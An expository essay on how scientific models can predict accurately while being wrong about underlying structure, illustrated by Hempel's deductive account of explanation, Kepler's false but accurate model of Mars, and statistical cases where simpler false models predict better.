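# Accurate predictions from wrong models: predictive success and explanatory truth in science

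## Prediction, explanation and underlying structure

Predictive success and explanatory truth are two standards for judging a scientific theory or model. A model succeeds predictively when its results agree with what observers go on to find. It is true as an explanation when the things, causes and laws in it are the ones that actually produce those findings. Scientists can seldom observe causes directly, so they commonly treat predictive success as evidence of explanatory truth. But a model can predict very well and still be wrong about what produces the observations. This can happen in several distinct ways, and a test that exposes one may miss another.

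*Predictive accuracy* is how close a model's predictions come to observations not used to build it. A tide table compiled from past records has high predictive accuracy if next year's high waters arrive within minutes of the printed times. The *underlying structure* is whatever produces the observations, which may include entities, causal relations, laws and symmetries. A symmetry is a change, such as a mirror reflection, that leaves a system or law the same. For the tides, the underlying structure includes the Moon, the Sun and the pull of both on the oceans of a turning Earth. An *explanation* is an account of why something happens that also lets us work out what would have happened under other conditions. Newton's account of the tides is an explanation because, unlike a tide table, it implies that an Earth without a Moon would still have tides, though smaller ones raised by the Sun alone.

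A *coarse model* leaves out or averages over details. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) describes a vase breaking both as stress and cracks spreading among countless molecules and as a cat knocking it off a shelf. The cat story is coarse, but nothing in it is false. An *idealization*, by contrast, is a false assumption made knowingly to keep a model usable. Astronomers idealize when they compute orbits as if no outside body acted on the planets. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1965) remarked in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that even their best forecasts rest on a premise about the future, for instance that no unexpected comet will hit Mars in the meantime.

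### The thesis that explanation and prediction share one form

For some decades the leading account of explanation treated explaining and predicting as almost the same thing. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) analyzed an explanation as a deductive argument whose premises state particular conditions and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its column drops briefly and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand with heat, mercury much more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the tube widens before the mercury has warmed, so the column must first fall and then rise.

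Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a scientific explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. Philosophers call this account the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful".

Hempel and Oppenheim held that the same analysis fits prediction, which differs from explanation only in timing and purpose. An argument that derives an event from laws and conditions is an explanation if it is given after the event and a prediction if it is given before. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, if known in time, "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon".

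A true conclusion can follow validly from false premises. From "all whales are fish" and "all fish live in water" it follows that whales live in water, which is true. Hempel and Oppenheim applied all four of their requirements for explanation to prediction as well, including the requirement that the premises be true. Taken strictly, this means that a forecast from a false law is not a proper scientific prediction, even if it turns out to be accurate. The accurate but false models of later science therefore do not directly refute their thesis. A direct refutation would need an argument whose premises are all true and which predicts but does not explain.

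The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger gave an example with a flagpole. If a 12-metre pole stands on level ground with the Sun 40 degrees above the horizon, its shadow is 14.3 metres long, because light travels in straight lines and the shadow's length is therefore the pole's height divided by the tangent of the Sun's elevation. This is a good prediction and a good explanation of the shadow. The same law and the same solar elevation also let us deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow. This backward argument meets all four requirements, and people do find heights this way, but nobody would accept that the pole is 12 metres high because its shadow is 14.3 metres long. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, gives the usual diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round. Cutting two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow to 11.9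 metres, but when the shadow grows as the Sun sinks, the pole's height doesn't change.

Hempel was not persuaded that this difference of direction matters much. He discussed the parallel case of a simple pendulum, in which a length of 100 centimetres goes with a period of two seconds. He suggested that people say the length explains the period because they can change the length at will and so control the period. But they can also change the period at will, he argued, by changing the length, and at a fixed place neither changes without the other. The weak point in this argument is its restriction to a fixed place. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum would still be 100 centimetres long but would have a period of nearly five seconds. The period can therefore change while the length stays the same, as one would expect if the length is among the causes of the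 period and not the reverse.

The barometer fails as an explanation for a different reason. Suppose, as Salmon does for argument's sake, that a storm follows whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply. One can then deduce a storm from a sharp drop, but neither causes the other, and the state of the atmosphere causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would be an *intervention* (setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value), and it would lower the reading without causing a storm. Lange and Kording mention a similar case from schools. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, presumably because aptitude affects both, so telling a struggling student to do less would be poor advice.

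Salmon's other standard cases also show that a deductive argument can predict an event without explaining it. Long before Newton, mariners knew how the tides kept step with the Moon and could have deduced the tides from that knowledge, but they had no account of the connection. In another example, an argument attributes John Jones's failure to become pregnant this year to his regular use of his wife's birth-control pills, since no man who takes them regularly becomes pregnant. The premises are true, and the same reasoning reliably predicts that he will not become pregnant next year, but the pills make no difference. An argument can therefore predict correctly every time even though one of its premises is irrelevant to the outcome, which matters when deciding which parts of a successful theory its success supports.

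By 1965 Hempel had split the thesis in two. He still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he now called it open to question whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. His own reason, however, concerned laws. A run of measurements may give excellent grounds for expecting the Earth's magnetic field to keep varying from day to day, yet explain nothing, because no general principle enters the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, one can respond to the flagpole and the pills either by adding a further condition to Hempel's model or by concluding that the point of explaining an event was never to show that it was to be expected. On either response, a deduction can have true premises and a true conclusion and still not explain the event.

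### Explanation with few predictions

The half of the thesis that Hempel kept also has difficulties. Michael Scriven, another critic, pointed to paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier infection went untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. A doctor who predicts that each such patient will not develop paresis will be right about three times in four. Yet when a patient does develop it, the syphilis seems to explain it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition alone is not an explanation, since otherwise buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes.

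Whether syphilis explains a patient's illness depends partly on the comparison being made. It explains why this patient fell ill and an uninfected neighbour did not, but not why this patient fell ill and three others with the same infection did not. Similarly, having a ticket explains why a man won and someone without a ticket did not, but not why he won and other ticket holders did not. Salmon thought the syphilis case counted against any version of the thesis that explanations could have been predictions if that version includes statistical explanations. The case does not count against the purely deductive version, but in that version the thesis only means that a conclusion follows from its premises.

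Evolution raised the same problem. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed in 1961 that biologists credit Darwin's theory with great explanatory power, although nobody had used it to predict the appearance of a new species. Hempel answered by distinguishing the story of evolution, which describes what appeared and died out when, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. He argued that if biologists knew enough about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors to explain their extinction, the same information would have supported at least a probabilistic prediction beforehand. That may be right, but researchers often get this information only from the aftermath. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland argues that scientists who study particular past events rarely reject a hypothesis over a failed prediction, and often accept one without any successful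 prediction, because the predictions are too vague to be strong tests. In such fields, a lack of successful predictions is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation.

In other fields there is little evidence of how well models predict, because few researchers test it. For *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims, and seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing. Shmueli argues that researchers in many disciplines assume that a model that explains well will also predict well.

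Toulmin used the history of astronomy to contrast prediction with explanation. Babylonian astronomers of the first millennium BC kept systematic records and used them to compute when the new crescent would appear and when an eclipse was possible. Eclipses recur in much the same order after 223 lunar months, a little over eighteen years, and one can use that cycle without knowing what an eclipse is. The early Greek thinkers of Ionia instead looked for explanations. Anaximander is said to have held that the Sun is an opening in a great wheel of fire and that an eclipse happens when the opening closes, which explains eclipses but gives no way to predict their dates. A history quoted in Science 2.0's *why greeks were theorists* describes the Greek natural philosophers as working "without any tradition of astronomical record-keeping or calculation", though the blog warns against overgeneralizing.

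Historians would now state the Babylonian half of Toulmin's comparison more carefully. In *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, Steele (2025) describes a continuing disagreement over whether this astronomy was theoretical or only fitted numbers to data, though he notes that specialists agree it was science. *Beyond Obsolescence*, a paper for a July 2026 conference of historians of science, points to recent studies of the theory underlying the Babylonian mathematical texts. Toulmin's point does not depend on the answer, because forecasting from the 223-month cycle requires no belief about causes, whatever the scribes believed about the heavens.

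### Ways of being wrong about structure

A model that predicts well can be wrong about structure in at least five ways, and some models combine them.

A model that predicts accurately may contain the wrong entities. The statistician William Farr found that in London's cholera epidemic of 1849, death rates fell steadily as a district's height above the Thames increased, and a simple formula based on height closely reproduced the figures. He blamed foul air near the river. But low districts also tended to have dirtier water, which actually carried the disease, so the formula fits either cause equally well. Distinguishing the two requires comparing places with the same air but different water.

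A model can predict accurately and still get the causal direction wrong, for example by treating a pole's shadow as the cause of its height. It can also assume direct causation where there is none, as between a falling barometer and a storm. More data of the same kind may not reveal the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which B causes both A and C. This implies the same statistical relations among the three as a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. Interventions can distinguish the two, because changing A changes C in the chain but not under the common cause.

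A wrong law can also seem correct. According to Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate uniformly, but gravity weakens with height. Over a drop of 100 metres, the acceleration changes by about three parts in 100,000, far too little for Galileo to have detected.

*Symmetry breaking*, the failure of a symmetry either in a law or in the state a system settles into, is easy to miss in averages. A flat plastic ruler pressed hard from both ends bows to one side, though nothing in the ruler or the force favours left or right. A model in which rulers stay straight correctly predicts an average displacement of roughly zero over a thousand trials, but its prediction is wrong for every individual trial, so the error can be found by looking at single cases.

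Finally, a model can reproduce the right pattern from the wrong parameters. Suppose a surveyor calculates the length of a flagpole's shadow using a height of 10 metres, when the pole is 12 metres tall, and an instrument that reads the Sun's elevation 5 degrees too low. When the Sun is between 40 and 60 degrees above the horizon, the two errors nearly cancel, and the calculated shadows are within 9 centimetres of the real ones. A summer of midday checks would therefore strengthen the surveyor's trust in the wrong height. But late in the afternoon, with the Sun at 20 degrees, the calculated shadow is 37.3 metres long and the real one is 33.0 metres.

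The midday checks test the method *inside the range* of past data. The observations are new, but the conditions resemble those under which the surveyor first found the method reliable. The late-afternoon check tests it *outside the range*, under conditions that the earlier data did not cover. Tests inside the range measure predictive accuracy but may barely test whether a model has the underlying structure right, since a false model and a true one may differ there by less than anyone can measure. Galileo's law, which treats gravity as constant, becomes inaccurate outside its range. At a height of 400 kilometres gravity is between 11 and 12 per cent weaker than at the ground, and at the distance of the Moon it is weaker by a factor of about 3,600.

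An intervention can take a model outside the range of its data without creating extreme conditions. Ordinary weather records, for example, do not include a barometer whose needle someone pushed down by hand. A failure outside the range does not show which assumption is wrong. The surveyor's errors that afternoon could come from a wrong height, a faulty instrument or sloping ground. Some rival theories agree on every possible observation, so no range of data can separate them, and philosophers disagree about how far success of any kind justifies belief in what nobody can observe. Often, though, checking a different quantity under the same conditions is enough to show that a model is wrong. Kepler did this with a model of Mars that gave the planet's longitudes correctly but its distances wrongly.

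## Kepler's false model of Mars, which gave the right longitudes

Johannes Kepler began work on the orbit of Mars in 1600, when he joined the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe in Bohemia. Tycho's naked-eye observations were the best anyone had made, accurate to about 2 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across. Kepler built a model of Mars that matched the planet's longitudes, its positions along the zodiac, to within about 2 arcminutes, and then proved the model false. He described this work in *Astronomia nova* (1609).

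### The equant

Once the Earth's motion is accounted for, Mars moves about 40 per cent faster through Capricorn than through Cancer, on the opposite side of the sky. The pattern repeats every 687 days, or one Martian year. In the second century AD, Ptolemy reproduced this variation with circles. His models had the Earth near the centre, but the geometry also works with the Sun in the Earth's place, and Kepler used it that way.

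If a planet moves at a constant speed round a circle, an observer away from the centre sees it move fastest where the circle comes nearest and slowest on the far side. Hipparchus had used this arrangement, the eccentric circle, for the Sun. But if the observer is far enough off centre to see the right variation in speed, the planet's distance varies about twice as much as it should. Ptolemy halved the displacement and produced the rest of the variation in speed by letting the planet's actual speed vary. He chose a point as far beyond the centre as the observer was on the near side, and made the planet sweep out equal angles in equal times as seen from that point. Astronomers later called this point the *equant*.

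Gallavotti (2008) notes in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* that nobody knows what reasoning led Ptolemy to the equant. Copernicus thought it "monstrous", according to *Had the planet mars not existed* (2009), because it broke the rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly on circles.

Kepler eventually found that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The equant works because of these two laws. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, explain why the other, empty focus is nearly an equant. The planet's angular speed seen from there is inversely proportional to the product of its distances from the two foci. Those distances always have the same sum on an ellipse, so when one grows the other shrinks and their product hardly changes. For Mars, the angular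 speed varies by less than 1 per cent around the empty focus, but by about 45 per cent around the Sun.

### Fitting the model to four oppositions

Kepler kept the circle and the equant but dropped Ptolemy's assumption that the centre lies halfway between the equant and the Sun. He called the result his "vicarious", or substitute, hypothesis. To fit this model, he needed the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun. An astronomer on Earth can observe that directly only at opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, so that Mars lies in the same direction from both. This happens about every 780 days. Kepler had twelve oppositions, ten observed by Tycho and two by himself.

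The model had four unknowns: the distances of the Sun and the equant from the centre, the direction of aphelion (the point of the orbit farthest from the Sun), and a time when Mars was at aphelion. Kepler therefore used four oppositions, from 1587, 1591, 1593 and 1595. He guessed the direction and the time, which gave him four lines from the equant to Mars. The observations gave four lines from the Sun, and Mars had to be where the matching lines crossed. If the four crossing points did not lie on one circle, he changed the direction of aphelion and tried again. If they did, but the circle's centre was not on the line between the Sun and the equant, he changed the time and started over.

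Kepler asked readers who found the method wearisome to pity him, since he had gone through it at least seventy times. The historian Owen Gingerich programmed a computer to do the same calculation, and it needed nine trials, according to the blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26*. Gingerich found from the manuscripts that Kepler had probably solved the problem about five times as he improved his data.

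Kepler placed the Sun 0.11332 from the centre of the circle and the equant 0.07232 from the centre on the opposite side, taking the circle's radius as 1. He then checked the model against the eight oppositions he had not used to fit it. According to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, the average discrepancy was about 50 arcseconds and the largest was 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds.

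### Why the longitudes came out right

Let *s* be the distance from the Sun to the centre and *q* the distance from the centre to the equant, both as fractions of the radius. Let *M* be the angle at the equant between Mars and perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun. *M* grows steadily with time. Seen from the centre, the angle is slightly larger, and the law of sines in the triangle formed by the equant, the centre and Mars gives the difference as very nearly *q* sin *M*:

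angle at the centre = *M* + *q* sin *M*

Moving from the centre to the Sun enlarges the angle again, by an amount that the law of sines gives in the same way. Substituting one result into the other, and dropping everything smaller than the squares of *s* and *q*, we get

angle at the Sun = *M* + (*s* + *q*) sin *M* + ½*s*(*s* + *q*) sin 2*M*

For a planet on an ellipse of eccentricity *e*, obeying the equal-area rule, the corresponding formula is

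angle at the Sun = *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*

The eccentricity, *e*, is the distance from the ellipse's centre to a focus, divided by half the length of the ellipse. For Mars it is 0.093. The two formulas agree if *s* + *q* = 2*e* and ½*s*(*s* + *q*) = (5/4)*e*². Substituting the first condition into the second gives *s* = 5*e*/4, and so *q* = 3*e*/4. The centre is then five eighths (0.625) of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler found 0.61 by trial and error, without knowing this algebra.

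The omitted terms are of order *e*³ and amount to at most about 2 arcminutes for Mars, roughly the smallest difference Tycho's instruments could detect. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, shows that the same 5:3 ratio is best for any small eccentricity. He suggests that if Ptolemy had used it, astronomers might have kept his model longer.

At Tycho's level of accuracy, the longitudes contain only two numbers that depend on the orbit's shape, the sizes of the sin *M* and sin 2*M* terms. Kepler's model had two adjustable lengths, so it could have matched almost any pair of values. The eight extra oppositions did test the model's predictions, but they gave little evidence that the orbit was a circle.

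### Latitudes and views from the side

At perihelion the fitted circle puts Mars at a distance of 1 − 5*e*/4 from the Sun, and the ellipse puts it at 1 − *e*. The circle's distance is therefore too small by *e*/4, or 2.3 per cent of the radius (2.0 per cent with the values Kepler found). At aphelion it is too large. At opposition this error lies along the line of sight, so it does not affect the longitude.

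The error in the model's distances affects the latitude of Mars, its angle above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. Kepler had already found, by three separate methods, that the orbit of Mars tilts by about 1°50′ to that plane. The closer Mars is to the Earth, the larger the latitude this tilt produces. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Mars at perihelion is 1.382 from the Sun, but Kepler's model put it at 1.351. At opposition its distance from the Earth is then 0.382 in reality and 0.351 in the model, so a 2 per cent error in distance from the Sun becomes an 8 per cent error in distance from the Earth. If Mars is also at its farthest from the plane, the model's latitude is too large by about 25 arcminutes. Near aphelion the latitude is too small, by up to 7 arcminutes, so no single change to the tilt could correct both errors.

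Kepler calculated distances from observed latitudes, which implied a value for *s* between 0.08000 and 0.09943. The vicarious hypothesis used 0.11332. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, on the website Kepler's Discovery, describes the mismatch as an error of 14 to 42 per cent in the distance between Mars and the Sun. Those percentages apply to *s*, and the distances themselves were off by only about 2 per cent.

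Observations away from opposition also indicated that the model's distances for Mars were wrong. When the Earth is not on the line between the Sun and Mars, an error in Mars's distance shifts the planet's predicted position. When Mars is at perihelion and 90 degrees from the Sun in the sky, Kepler's model puts it nearly 1.4 degrees from its true position.

Tycho's chief assistant, Longomontanus, had an earlier model that failed in a similar way. It fitted the longitudes at opposition to within 2 arcminutes over more than forty years, but it was wrong about latitudes and about observations away from opposition. In a passage quoted in *From Kepler to Ptolemy 24*, Kepler recalled that he and Longomontanus had at first disagreed strongly about whether a model could be false after succeeding all the way around the zodiac.

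Kepler had assumed a circular orbit and a fixed equant, and when his model failed he wrote that "one or the other or perhaps both are false". The error could also have come from his theory of the Earth's motion, which all his triangles relied on. According to Gallavotti, Kepler spent about a year checking that theory. He found that the Earth's orbit needed an equant too, but correcting this made no appreciable difference to the problem with Mars.

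### Eight arcminutes

The obvious fix was to return to Ptolemy's halfway point. Setting *s* = *q* = *e* gives the right distances at perihelion and aphelion, but it makes the coefficient of sin 2*M* equal to *e*² instead of (5/4)*e*². The missing *e*²/4 causes errors in longitude of up to 7.4 arcminutes, which are largest about an eighth of the way round from perihelion or aphelion. Kepler found discrepancies of up to 8 arcminutes.

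For Mars, the three ways of placing the Sun and the equant compare like this:

| Arrangement | *s* | *q* | Main error in longitude | Error in distance at perihelion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentric circle, no separate equant | 2*e* | 0 | 22′ | 9.3% of the radius |
| Ptolemy's halfway centre | *e* | *e* | 7.4′ | none |
| Best fit to the longitudes | 5*e*/4 | 3*e*/4 | about 2′ | 2.3% of the radius |

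Ptolemy had not claimed an accuracy better than 10 arcminutes, so by his standards the halfway model was a success. Kepler trusted Tycho's observations to be more accurate than that, and he wrote that "these eight minutes alone will have led the way" to the reform of astronomy. Fitzpatrick (2010), in *Kepler's Model of the Solar System*, thinks Kepler might well have stopped at the halfway model if Tycho's data had been a little worse or the orbit of Mars a little rounder. The formula *e*²/4 supports this, since it gives an error of about 2 arcminutes for Jupiter, at the edge of what Tycho could detect, and about a quarter of an arcminute for the Earth.

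The halfway model also got distances wrong, though by much less. Formulas in Fitzpatrick's *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) imply that the halfway model's circle puts Mars about 0.4 per cent too far from the Sun when the planet is midway between perihelion and aphelion. The ellipse is narrower than the circle by the same amount.

### How far a false hypothesis can yield the truth

In chapter 21 of *Astronomia nova*, Kepler examined why, and to what extent, a false hypothesis may yield the truth. According to the summary in the Tufts notes, he concluded that the equant's position affects the longitudes more than the centre's does.

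In the formula for the circle, the large term is (*s* + *q*) sin *M*, where *s* + *q* is the distance between the Sun and the equant, which Kepler had right. Moving the centre along the line between them affects only the small term. Kepler's centre was out of place by 2 per cent of the radius, which changes the longitudes by at most 6 or 7 arcminutes. Moving the equant by the same amount would have changed them by more than a degree. But the error in the centre changes Mars's distance from the Sun at perihelion by the full 2 per cent of the radius, while moving the equant would leave that distance unchanged.

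Kepler went on using the vicarious hypothesis to calculate longitudes after he had refuted it. He could justify this because he had checked it at opposition for the direction of Mars from the Sun, which does not depend on the Earth's position. The false model also helped him find the true orbit. Boccaletti (2001) describes in *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* how Kepler combined a circular orbit with his equal-area rule and compared the resulting longitudes with those of the vicarious hypothesis. They agreed at perihelion, at aphelion and midway between, but differed by about 8 arcminutes in the intervals. This time he gave up the circle, and after trying several ovals he reached the ellipse.

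Before he had these results, Kepler had already disputed the astronomer Ursus's view that astronomical hypotheses are only devices for calculation, neither true nor false. In a reply written around 1600, Kepler maintained that even when two hypotheses give the same motions, each has "its own peculiar corollary in the physical realm", and that results derived from a false hypothesis cannot be true in every respect. His work on Mars supported this, but only because he could measure something besides longitude at opposition, since those longitudes alone would have given him no reason to doubt the model.

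### Ptolemy, Copernicus and epicycles

Ptolemy was in nearly that position, because he could measure the planets' angles but not their distances. His models also had an *epicycle*, a small circle whose centre travels round a larger one called the deferent. For Mars, the epicycle reproduced the loops the planet seems to make as the Earth overtakes it. Rushkin points out that Ptolemy knew the ratio of the two circles' sizes but could not find the size of either.

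The Moon was an exception. To get its longitudes right, Ptolemy used a mechanism in which the Moon's distance from the Earth changed by almost a factor of two. The Moon should then have looked nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, but its apparent width plainly doesn't change that much. It is not known why this didn't seem to trouble Ptolemy, but it did trouble Copernicus, who replaced the mechanism with a second small epicycle that gave about equally good longitudes.

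For Mars, Copernicus replaced the equant with extra epicycles. Gallavotti calculates that the two schemes differ by only about 4 arcminutes in the longitude of Mars, when observations were accurate to about 10 arcminutes. Putting the Sun at the centre did not make forecasts accurate either. The Prutenic Tables, based on Copernicus's work, misplaced Mars by almost 5 degrees in 1593. Kepler attributed part of the error to measuring orbits from the centre of the Earth's orbit instead of from the Sun. The Tufts class notes *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) credit his reforms with predictions between ten and a hundred times more accurate than any before.

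Copernicus supplied a way to calculate the planets' distances. If the loops of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all result from the Earth's own motion, their epicycles must all be the size of the Earth's orbit, which fixes the scale of the whole system. Kepler could then work out the distance of Mars by triangulation and compare it with the distance his model gave.

Epicycles have a drawback as evidence, because enough of them can match any motion built from a fixed set of periods as closely as one likes, including motion on an ellipse. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli pointed out that a chain of epicycles is a *Fourier series*, a sum of regular rotations at different speeds. Each circle is one term, and its radius is the size of that term. Copernicus's circles for Mars are the leading terms of the series for Kepler's ellipse: a main circle of radius 1, a fixed offset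 of 3*e*/2 and a small circle of radius *e*/2 turning twice as fast. The next circle would have a radius of only about 0.003.

The success of epicycles was poor evidence that planets move on circles, since astronomers could have fitted a planet that moved quite differently by adding more epicycles. It was better evidence that the motions are regular and have only a few basic periods, which is true. Newton, who later showed how gravitation produces elliptical orbits, thought Kepler had only guessed the ellipse. The Tufts notes suggest that he worried more generally that too many hypotheses can fit the same data.

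But the ellipse with its equal-area rule is much less flexible than a chain of circles. A single number, *e*, fixes both terms in the longitudes, as well as the range of distances from the Sun and the narrowness of the orbit. In Kepler's fit to the longitudes, half the distance between the Sun and the equant was 0.0928, within the range of 0.080 to 0.0994 that he got from the latitudes. With separate circles, an astronomer could have matched the longitudes and the distances one at a time, but could not have predicted either from the other.

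## When a simpler, false statistical model predicts better than the true one

Kepler could reject the halfway model of Mars because its predictions were off by up to 8 arcminutes, more than the error in Tycho's observations. With noisier observations, scientists may not notice that a model is false. The false model can even predict better than the true one if they estimate the parameters of both from the same limited data.

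### Three parts of a prediction's error

Suppose a quantity *Y* depends on a measured quantity *x* through some rule *f*(*x*), plus random noise that averages zero and has variance σ². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A statistician estimates the rule from a sample and uses the estimate to predict a new *Y*. Averaged over all the samples the statistician might have drawn, the squared error of the prediction is a sum:

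expected squared error = noise + squared bias + estimation variance

The noise, σ², remains even for someone who knows *f* exactly. *Bias* is the gap between *f*(*x*) and the average of the estimates across samples, and it arises when the model has the wrong form. *Estimation variance* is the scatter of the estimates from one sample to the next. Shmueli traces part of the difference between explanatory and predictive modelling to this sum. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants the smallest total and may accept some bias to reduce variance.

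A true model has no bias, but its coefficients still have to be estimated from data. Linear regression predicts *Y* from a weighted sum of variables. Estimating *d* coefficients from *n* observations gives the predictions an average variance of *d*σ²/*n* at the observed values of those variables. Each additional coefficient therefore adds σ²/*n* to the error, whether or not its variable has a real effect.

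### Leaving out a real cause

Suppose a plant's daily growth depends on sunshine and, slightly, on temperature:

growth = *a* × sunshine + *b* × temperature + noise

Here, sunshine and temperature are measured as departures from their averages. A false model that leaves out temperature has one coefficient to estimate instead of two.

Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, studied this trade-off for linear models. In Shmueli's statement of their result, a model that wrongly omits *q* variables predicts better when

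*q*σ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

X₂ contains the omitted variables' values in the *n* observations, and β₂ contains their true effects. Multiplying by (I − H₁) removes the part of the omitted variables that a weighted sum of the kept ones can reproduce. The left-hand side is the total estimation variance that the omission avoids over the *n* observations, and the right-hand side is the total squared bias it causes.

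With a single omitted variable the condition becomes much simpler. Let *b* be its true effect, *v* its variance and ρ its correlation with the variable that stays in. The kept variable can reproduce a share ρ² of the omitted one's variance, so omission improves the predictions when

σ² > *nb*²*v*(1 − ρ²)

Dividing both sides by *nv*(1 − ρ²) leaves *b*² on the right and the square of the standard error of *b* on the left. The standard error is the typical error in estimating *b* from the full model, so a forecaster predicts better by leaving out a variable whose true effect is smaller than this error.

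Take σ = 1, *b* = 0.1 and *v* = 1. If sunshine and temperature are unrelated, the false model predicts better with fewer than 100 observations. If their correlation is 0.9, it predicts better with up to about 526. The expected squared errors are:

| Observations | True model | False model, no correlation | False model, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0400 | 1.0300 | 1.0219 |
| 100 | 1.0200 | 1.0200 | 1.0119 |
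| 400 | 1.0050 | 1.0125 | 1.0044 |
| 1,000 | 1.0020 | 1.0110 | 1.0029 |

These differences are small beside the noise, which contributes 1 to every entry. But suppose a scientist fits both models to 50 days and then compares them on a great many new ones. The false model will predict better about half the time if sunshine and temperature are unrelated, and about three times in four if their correlation is 0.9. The scientist might then wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's warning that "a parsimonious but less true model can have a higher predictive validity".

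Correlation helps the false model because sunshine can stand in for temperature. If the true effect of sunshine is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.9, the false model's coefficient for sunshine averages 0.59, since it absorbs most of temperature's effect. This works while sunny days tend to be warm. If someone fits both models to 1,000 such days and then predicts growth on days when sunshine and temperature are unrelated, the true model's lead grows from 0.0009 to 0.0086. With fewer than 526 days of data, however, the false model would still predict better on those days, because the true model's estimate of *b* would be so poor.

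### Akaike's criterion

In practice, forecasters don't know *b*, so they must use an estimate to check the condition. The square of the estimate exceeds *b*² on average by one squared standard error, so the forecaster should drop the variable when the squared estimate is less than twice the squared standard error, rather than the squared standard error itself. This means dropping it when the estimate is within about 1.41 standard errors of zero.

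The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a general version of this rule in the early 1970s. It uses the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis. A model here is a family of hypotheses, such as all straight lines, and fitting it means choosing the member with the highest likelihood. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood because logarithms turn products into sums.

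*Simplicity in Model Selection* (John Norton, 2012) compares two models of a coin that lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses. One model assumes the coin is fair and has no adjustable parameters. The other allows any chance of heads, and the best-fitting chance is 0.55. The log-likelihood is −69.31 for the fair coin and −68.81 for the fitted chance, so the fitted model looks better, as it would for any result except exactly 50 heads. But if the statistician had fitted the chance to an earlier sample with 42 heads, the estimate would have been 0.42, and its log-likelihood on the sample with 55 heads would have been −72.23, well below the fair coin's.

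Norton then averages over all the samples the coin could produce. On the sample that produced it, an estimate scores higher than the true chance of heads by ½ on average. On new samples it scores lower by ½. The score on the original sample therefore overstates performance on new data by 1. Every adjustable parameter adds the same amount, which gives Akaike's theorem in its simplest form:

estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting member − number of parameters

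The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a model's maximized log-likelihood minus its number of fitted parameters, all multiplied by −2, and the criterion favors the model with the lowest AIC. For 100 tosses, the fair-coin model has a lower AIC than a model that estimates the probability of heads if there are 43 to 57 heads.

The model that predicts best need not be true. If a coin's real chance of heads is 0.52, the fair-coin model is false, and its estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0004. The frequency of heads in *n* tosses, used as an estimate instead, has an expected squared error of about 0.25/*n*, which is larger than 0.0004 until *n* reaches about 625. With fewer tosses than that, anyone predicting further tosses does better on average by assuming that the coin is fair.

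### Simplicity as a guide to prediction

People have often taken simplicity as a sign of truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes Newton's rule that nature "does not indulge in the luxury of superfluous causes". Others doubt that nature is so simple, and Francis Crick thought the preference for simple theories could be "a very dangerous implement in biology".

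Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, used Akaike's theorem to argue that data can support a choice between a line and a more complicated curve through scattered points, because they allow an estimate of how accurately each form will predict. On the traditional view, data cannot settle this choice, so scientists must rely on simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities. For Forster and Sober, simplicity matters even if nature is complicated, because families of curves with many parameters tend to fit the noise in old data and then do badly on new data.

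Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, explains why preferring the simpler family of models cannot, in such cases, mean preferring the more probable one. Compare all straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, with all parabolas, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Every straight line belongs to the second family, as a parabola with *c* = 0, so the family of lines can never be the more probable of the two, as Karl Popper pointed out. One could exclude *c* = 0 from the parabolas, but then favouring the lines means thinking it more probable that *c* is exactly zero than that it is not. Sober compares this to expecting a very sharp dart, dropped on a mile-long line, to land exactly at its beginning. The lines can still be the better choice for prediction.

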